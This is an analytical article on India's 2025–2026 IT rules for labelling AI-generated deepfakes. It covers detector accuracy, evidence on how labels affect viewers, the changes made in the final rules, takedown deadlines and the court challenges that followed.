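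Only a third of the existing deepfakes had a label, which is more worrying. Those with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The people who posted them may have removed the signals or used tools that never added any. The sample was small, and Rijsbosch and colleagues identified the deepfakes by eye, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

Their audit also partly supports the draft's requirement that labels be prominent. Only 60% of the AI labels they found on Instagram, and 82% on YouTube, were visible without opening the description. Of the 31 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts with a mark in the picture itself, 14 had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. A viewer could easily miss that symbol, but this does not show that a label needs to cover a tenth of the screen.

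### Whether automated verification can work

Software can read a surviving C2PA record fairly easily. Files without one are much harder to judge, and a fraudster is likely to upload those.

A senior ministry official later defended the similar duty in the final rules by saying it only required detection that large platforms already performed. Platform policies partly support this claim. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of those policies, found 13 platforms that say they label AI content automatically. Nine platforms described looking for embedded signals, and Pinterest said it had also developed classifiers for images without obvious markers. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on videos uploaded there from July.

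WITNESS, which has analysed suspected deepfakes through its Deepfake Rapid Response Force and developed the TRIED benchmark for detection tools, told MeitY that detectors give inconsistent results across file types and contexts, flagging genuine material and missing synthetic material. Detectors also do not show what AI was used for, so a restored photograph and a fabricated one can get the same result. The submission gives no error rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem would be for a platform with its own detector.

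Other recent tests had similar results. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled all but one of them. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Google's chatbot Gemini. It recognised all five images from Google's own generator, even with the visible watermarks removed, but did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora. Five images is a very small sample and chatbots are not dedicated detectors, but the result fits the general pattern that companies' tools recognise their own output better than other companies' output.

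A detector's usefulness also depends on how much of the material it checks is synthetic. In an invented example, users upload 100 million files, of which 5% are synthetic. A detector catches 90% of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It correctly flags 4.5 million files and misses 500,000, but it also flags 4.75 million of the 95 million genuine files. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though most people would call such a detector good.

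The result changes a lot with the assumptions. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine files, it would produce 950,000 false flags, about 17% of all flags. If a quarter of uploads were synthetic, about 14% of the original detector's flags would be wrong. Stanusch and colleagues found that AI content made up roughly a quarter of TikTok's top search results, but only for selected hashtags, so this is weak evidence about uploads in general. A platform could also reduce false flags by checking for metadata first and using the detector only on the remaining files, or by requiring stronger evidence before adding a label, though the stricter standard would miss more fakes. Whether the draft was workable therefore depended on figures that it did not require platforms to publish. DSCI's suggestion of auditable accuracy for high-risk content would have helped with this.

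Platforms also need a way to correct labelling mistakes. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its internal system has applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals such as metadata. This seems a sensible compromise, but it would have carried some legal risk under the draft, because a platform that let someone remove a correct label might have "failed to act upon" synthetic content.

European data suggest that platforms remove synthetic media far more often than they label it. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) examined 153 million moderation decisions that platforms had reported to an EU database under the heading of synthetic media. About 130 million were removals, 19 million reduced a post's visibility, and only 1.4 million were labels. Platforms made 98% of the decisions on their own initiative. This supports the government's claim that they already moderate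 such material on a huge scale. It also lends some support to the rights groups' fear of over-removal, but the database does not show that platforms acted because a post was synthetic, and they may have removed many posts for fraud or nudity.

### What labels do to viewers

Even an accurate label is useful only if it changes people's beliefs in the right direction. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which people saw posts containing AI-generated images, some with labels and some without. The labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The larger reduction would move a person from the middle of the group to roughly the 40th percentile. The labels had a smaller effect on people's stated willingness to share the posts.

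That modest benefit does not extend to every kind of content. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested written arguments about public policy on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although 92% of those told who or what had written the message believed what they were told. This weakens the government's case less than it seems to, because an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it, whereas a video of a politician taking a bribe is evidence only if it is real.

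Even then, a label may not undo the damage. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175 to 275 participants each, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. The video could still influence people who had been warned that it was fake. A follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake accusation instead. The warning made people trust the video less but only partly reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt. This gives victims of deepfakes a strong reason to prefer removal to labelling.

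Labels can also lead people to misjudge whether a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed participants 24 simulated social media posts that combined real or AI-generated images with true or misleading claims. According to a summary by Ruhr University Bochum, people who saw labels often judged true claims to be false when an AI-generated image accompanied them. They also became more confident in claims illustrated with real photographs taken out of context. Viewers seem to treat labels as evidence of whether a caption is true, although the labels only indicate how the image was made.

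The risk grows when platforms label only some of the synthetic content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested this in two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Participants who saw labels on some posts rated the unlabelled ones as more authentic. A fraudster's unlabelled video would therefore look more trustworthy next to an honest advertiser's labelled one. Because two-thirds of the deepfakes in the 2026 audit had no label, this is probably the most serious practical objection to the draft.

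However, platforms had started adding AI labels well before the draft, so some of this effect already existed. A rule that raised the share of labelled fakes could reduce the effect or strengthen people's trust in whatever remained unlabelled, and the experiments do not show which would happen.

Creators who honestly declare their use of AI may also lose audience interest. In an experiment, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or an AI-generated one. People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about the picture's origin. If audiences react this way to AI content, creators have a reason not to declare it.

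It is also unclear how far these results apply in India. The persuasion study tested Americans and the newsletter study tested British adults, most of whom presumably read the labels in their first language. An Indian voter may see a clip in Bhojpuri with an English label, after a relative has forwarded it several times. Höltervennhoff and colleagues put the words "AI-Generated" in the top-right corner of the image, so MeitY can learn little from their study about whether a label covering 10% of the picture would have worked better or would only have made the unlabelled videos more convincing.

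## What the government changed, kept and added

By December 2025 MeitY had finished consulting industry. In an interview with the news agency PTI, carried by Business Standard, IT Secretary S. Krishnan called companies "fairly responsible" and said there had been no serious pushback. He said their main request was that the rules distinguish substantive changes made with AI from routine enhancements, such as the improvements a phone's camera makes to a photograph.

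Both the IAMAI and BSA had asked for that, but Krishnan understated their opposition. The IAMAI had called the draft "unimplementable", and BSA had opposed any compulsory visible display. His description best fits DSCI, which accepted visible labels on high-risk content. Companies may also have objected less strongly in meetings than in writing. Krishnan promised to accommodate the request about routine edits, but he did not want to exempt an edit just because it was small. Software that changes two or three words in a real recording can change what the speaker seems to mean.

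### The narrower definition and the end of the 10% label

MeitY published the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

| Matter | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any information that reasonably appears authentic or true | Audio and visual content that appears real and depicts a person or event |
| Routine edits | No exclusion | Exclusion for good-faith edits that do not materially alter the content |
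| Label from creation tools | At least 10% of the picture, or within the first 10% of the audio | A prominent label with no minimum size |
| Metadata | An alternative to a label, at least on paper | Compulsory alongside the label, where technically feasible |
| Duties of large platforms | User declaration, verification and label | The same |
| Removal of labels or metadata | Banned | Banned |
| Unlawful synthetic content | Existing duty of reasonable efforts | New duty to use technical measures to prevent it |
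| Deadline after a court or government order | Existing limit of 36 hours, left alone | 3 hours |
| Deadline after a complaint about nudity or impersonation | Existing limit of 24 hours, left alone | 2 hours |
| Identity of a user who breaks the rules | No provision | Possible disclosure to the complainant |

The new definition covers only content that appears "real, authentic or true" and depicts an individual or event in a way "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from a natural person" or a real-world event, according to *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal. The definition no longer covers text. LiveLaw's *Centre Notifies IT Rules Amendment To Regulate AI Generated Content* (2026) lists exclusions for everyday edits, changes that make content more accessible, material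 for study or training, and formatting or technical fixes made in good faith. MeitY later confirmed in FAQs that educational content and technical changes need no label if they misrepresent nothing, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026).

The changes exclude most of the absurd cases, including the colour-corrected photograph and BSA's text summary. The doctor whose Hindi advice is dubbed into Tamil in her cloned voice is still a difficult case, because the software makes her speech more accessible by fabricating a recording of it. Realistic satirical deepfakes are still covered. The new definition also creates a gap. AI-generated photographs of empty rooms in a fraudulent flat advertisement depict no individual and, arguably, no event, so they may not need a label.

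Rule 3(3)(a)(ii) replaces the 10% minimum with a requirement that the label ensure "prominent visibility in the visual display". The draft seemed to let services choose between a label and metadata. The final rules require both, but metadata only "to the extent technically feasible". WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) points out that the rules do not define that phrase, name an open standard such as C2PA or require a cryptographic signature. Each company can therefore invent its own format, which other companies' software may not be able to read.

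WITNESS also objects that the compulsory identifier traces a file to the service that made it without recording what the AI did. Its example is a human rights group that uses generative tools to subtitle its footage. This example is weak because the exclusions for accessibility and transcription probably take that footage outside the definition. The objection is stronger for a video in which AI has blurred a witness's face or replaced her voice, because viewers have good reason to want to know that the rest is real and can't learn that from an identifier for the software.

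The draft's rule 3(3) applied to services that help people make or alter synthetic content. According to WITNESS, the final rule also applies to services that help people disseminate it, which would include Instagram and YouTube. If so, the ban on removing metadata now covers hosts as well as toolmakers, which would close one of the draft's worst gaps. A platform that strips C2PA data from uploads, as all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test did, may then be in breach.

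MeitY kept the duties on large platforms almost unchanged, and platforms that neglect them can still lose safe harbour. It also kept the clause that brings synthetic content under the existing rules on unlawful material.

### Deadlines, filters and identity disclosure

The most contentious parts of the final rules were not in the draft. An intermediary now has three hours to remove material after receiving a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official. It has two hours to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or morphed images. The rules also cut the time limit for resolving ordinary complaints from 15 days to seven, and for certain urgent ones from 72 hours to 36.

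The three-hour limit replaced a 36-hour limit in the earlier rules, which the draft had left unchanged. The IFF's statement, which NewsClick published in full, mistakenly describes the change as a reduction from 36 hours "in the draft", and ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) places the 36 hours in both the draft and the earlier rules. The mistake weakens the IFF's own complaint, because if the draft had proposed 36 hours, respondents would at least have known that MeitY was considering deadlines. The IFF also links the two-hour limit to orders of the Grievance Appellate Committees, the government panels that hear appeals against platforms' decisions, whereas Vikaspedia links it to users' complaints under rule 3(2)(b).

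The new deadlines apply to all content, synthetic or not, as CCIA, a technology trade body based in Washington, stresses in *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026). The consultation was about deepfakes, but the resulting rules also change how quickly a web host must remove an ordinary newspaper article. They apply to hosts of every size. A small Indian host that receives an order at 2 a.m. has until 5 a.m. to find somebody who can read it, and that person will probably comply without asking whether the order is lawful.

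The two-hour limit is easier to defend, because victims of sexual deepfakes need removal more than a label, and more people see the material with each hour of delay. WITNESS accepts that fast removal is justified for intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. But the limit also covers impersonation, and a complaint is enough to trigger it without an order from a court or an official, so a politician could plausibly use it to seek the removal of a realistic satirical clip.

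Rule 3(3)(a)(i) adds a duty for intermediaries to use technical measures, including automated tools, to prevent synthetic content that violates "any law for the time being in force". The prohibited material includes child sexual abuse material, false documents or electronic records, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. The IFF fears that the ban on false documents could "criminalize" legitimate uses of AI in preparing documents. This is overstated, because the rule requires intermediaries to block content and does not itself create an offence. The IFF's concern about satire is sounder. Under the draft, a deadpan deepfake of a minister could have stayed up with a label. Now software has to classify the clip as likely to deceive or not, possibly before anyone has seen it.

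This duty leaves the government in a weaker legal position than the draft did. *Shreya Singhal* is a closer precedent against the final rules than against the draft, because platforms must now judge whether a video is unlawful, not just whether it is synthetic. The 1999 cinema case no longer helps the government, since a filter that blocks a video restrains speech. The government would have to justify the filter on one of the grounds listed in Article 19(2). It could do so fairly easily for a fake that defames someone or incites a riot, but much less easily for a convincing but harmless hoax.

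The last major addition, rule 3(1)(ca)(ii)(III), concerns anonymity. The IFF reads it as requiring intermediaries to disclose a violating user's identity to any complainant who claims to be a victim, even without a court order. WITNESS reads it as permitting disclosure, and quotes the qualification "in accordance with applicable law". Vikaspedia likewise lists disclosure among the actions an intermediary may have to take "where required under applicable law". The IFF's reading therefore looks too strong. Even so, WITNESS found no requirement to warn the user first, no way to contest the identification and no clear standard for testing the complainant's claim. Activists who post anonymously would have to rely on a platform's lawyers to insist on a court order.

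The drafting shows signs of haste. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that had cited India's code of criminal procedure but not the penal code, which defines the offences. The corrections did not change the labelling requirements or deadlines.

### Whose objections counted

The IFF, which had already wanted MeitY to withdraw the draft, called the final rules a "regression" from it. WITNESS welcomed the audio-visual scope, the exclusions and the end of the 10% label as "genuine improvements", but criticised nearly everything that MeitY had added. WITNESS's verdict is the better one on labelling, where the final rules are clearly narrower, though "regression" is a fair description of the changes on removal.

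CCIA objected mainly to the process. It said MeitY had added substantial duties that were not in the consultation draft and given companies ten days to comply, and it asked the government to pause the rules and consult again. Ten days is very little time to build a declaration screen, a detector and a labelling system for a service with hundreds of millions of users, even for a company that already has some of the parts. CCIA's complaint that nobody can reliably detect AI-generated text is less persuasive because the definition no longer covers text.

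CCIA and WITNESS also disagree about whom the rules bind. CCIA believes they impose uniform duties on everyone from data centres to applications, including model developers who cannot see what users do. WITNESS believes the duties in practice apply to platforms and not to developers. Both readings are possible because MeitY never settled whether an AI service is an intermediary.

MeitY mostly made changes that both industry and rights groups had requested, above all narrowing the definition and dropping the 10% label. It adopted far fewer of the requests that came from only one side. It kept the compulsory visible mark, which BSA had wanted removed. WITNESS says MeitY adopted none of its requests for notice to users, a right of appeal and public reporting on removals. The rules also leave out the circuit breakers for fast-spreading posts that IT for Change had asked for.

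The evidence is too thin to conclude that MeitY listened only where everyone agreed. A change that matches a request may not have been caused by it, and officials could have realised on their own that a banner across a tenth of every picture would be unpopular. Krishnan said in December that MeitY was asking other ministries which suggestions to accept, and their advice is not public. The shorter deadlines could equally have come from those ministries or from the Election Commission, which had given parties three hours to take down unlawful impersonations the previous October. MeitY's approach to disclosure does not make the cause easier to establish, since it said it would not disclose the comments it received in its next consultation, in April 2026, according to Outlook Money's *Tighter norms MeitY proposes continuous label visibility* (2026).

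### The label rule since February

Officials soon conceded part of CCIA's point about time. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* (2026), citing The Economic Times, reported that the government would let platforms adapt their systems before enforcing the rules strictly. In return, companies would have to be ready to demonstrate that their detection and labelling worked. Telecomlive's *Social media companies to get time to build audit-ready AI labelling* (2026) reported on 11 March only that the government "may" allow the time. The reprieve is useful to platforms, but it does not bind private litigants. The rules had been in force since 20 February, so a litigant could still ask a court to strip a platform of safe harbour.

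On 21 April, MeitY proposed tightening the label requirement again by replacing "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content". According to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026), the ministry added this proposal to a package of amendments it had published on 30 March, and moved the deadline for comments from 29 April to 7 May to allow for it. The package also included a more controversial proposal to make MeitY's advisories binding. Four days before the label proposal appeared, Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) had urged the government to withdraw the package, so its criticism was not about labels.

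The proposal settles how long a label must stay on screen, which the October 2025 draft had also left open. A good practical argument for a continuous label is that people share clips cut from longer videos, and a notice shown only in the opening seconds is missing from clips taken later in the video. A continuous label appears in every clip, though someone can still deliberately crop it out.

The wording is ambiguous when only part of a work is AI-generated. Suppose a 90-minute documentary contains an eight-second AI reconstruction. ThePrint sensibly reads the rule as requiring the label for as long as the AI-generated part runs. But "the content" could also mean the whole film, and a cautious broadcaster might then label 90 minutes of mostly genuine footage as synthetic. MeitY could fix this by adding a few words.

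MeitY had apparently not adopted the package by late August, when an official said it might notify the rule on binding advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). By early December there was no sign that the continuous-label requirement had become law, so the February standard of prominence apparently still applied.

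Two press reports in August added to the confusion by mistakenly presenting limits from the February rules as a new proposal. On 6 August Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament about the three-hour and two-hour limits. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) and Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) both described these as new, and Singh gave 36 hours as the current deadline. But every limit that Singh lists for orders and complaints matches the February rules, and in the news agency report in Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), Prasada describes what intermediaries are "now required" to do.

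### Challenges in court

The litigation so far concerns removal much more than labels. The comedian Kunal Kamra and Haresh Jagtiani went to the Bombay High Court on 4 February, six days before MeitY published the final rules. They argue that the government's takedown portal lets officials order removals without the notice, hearing and reasoned orders that a separate blocking power requires (Particle News, *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal*). They challenged rule 3(1)(d) as amended in 2025, when it still allowed 36 hours for removal. The February rules cut this to three hours, which makes their complaint more pressing because it leaves even less time for anyone to object. In July, five months after the filing, the court gave the government until the 29th to respond (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*).

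Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reports a High Court ruling that notifying affected users of takedown orders is essential to natural justice, although the rules do not require it. The ruling supports the rights groups' position on notice and is close to what WITNESS had asked for and MeitY had left out.

Two newer cases in the Delhi High Court challenge automated blocking. The legal news site LiveLaw wants Instagram to restore two reels about Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw (2026), reporting on its own case, says the court issued notice on 19 November, which asks the other side to respond but is not a finding that the complaint is justified. Six days later Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, sued MeitY, the Home Ministry and Meta. Jha (2026) reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using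 Rahul Gandhi's name* that the petition accuses Meta of using the Congress leader's name and photographs as keywords for blocking posts. The petition also challenges the legal duty to find and block content with automated tools.

Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to India's automated takedown mandate. If that is right, the over-removal that SFLC.in predicted has happened. But the allegation about keywords comes from one party to a political dispute, and it is unclear how much of the surge relates to synthetic media. A filter built only to stop unlawful AI-generated content should not have blocked a reel reporting on a court hearing, which is not an obvious deepfake.
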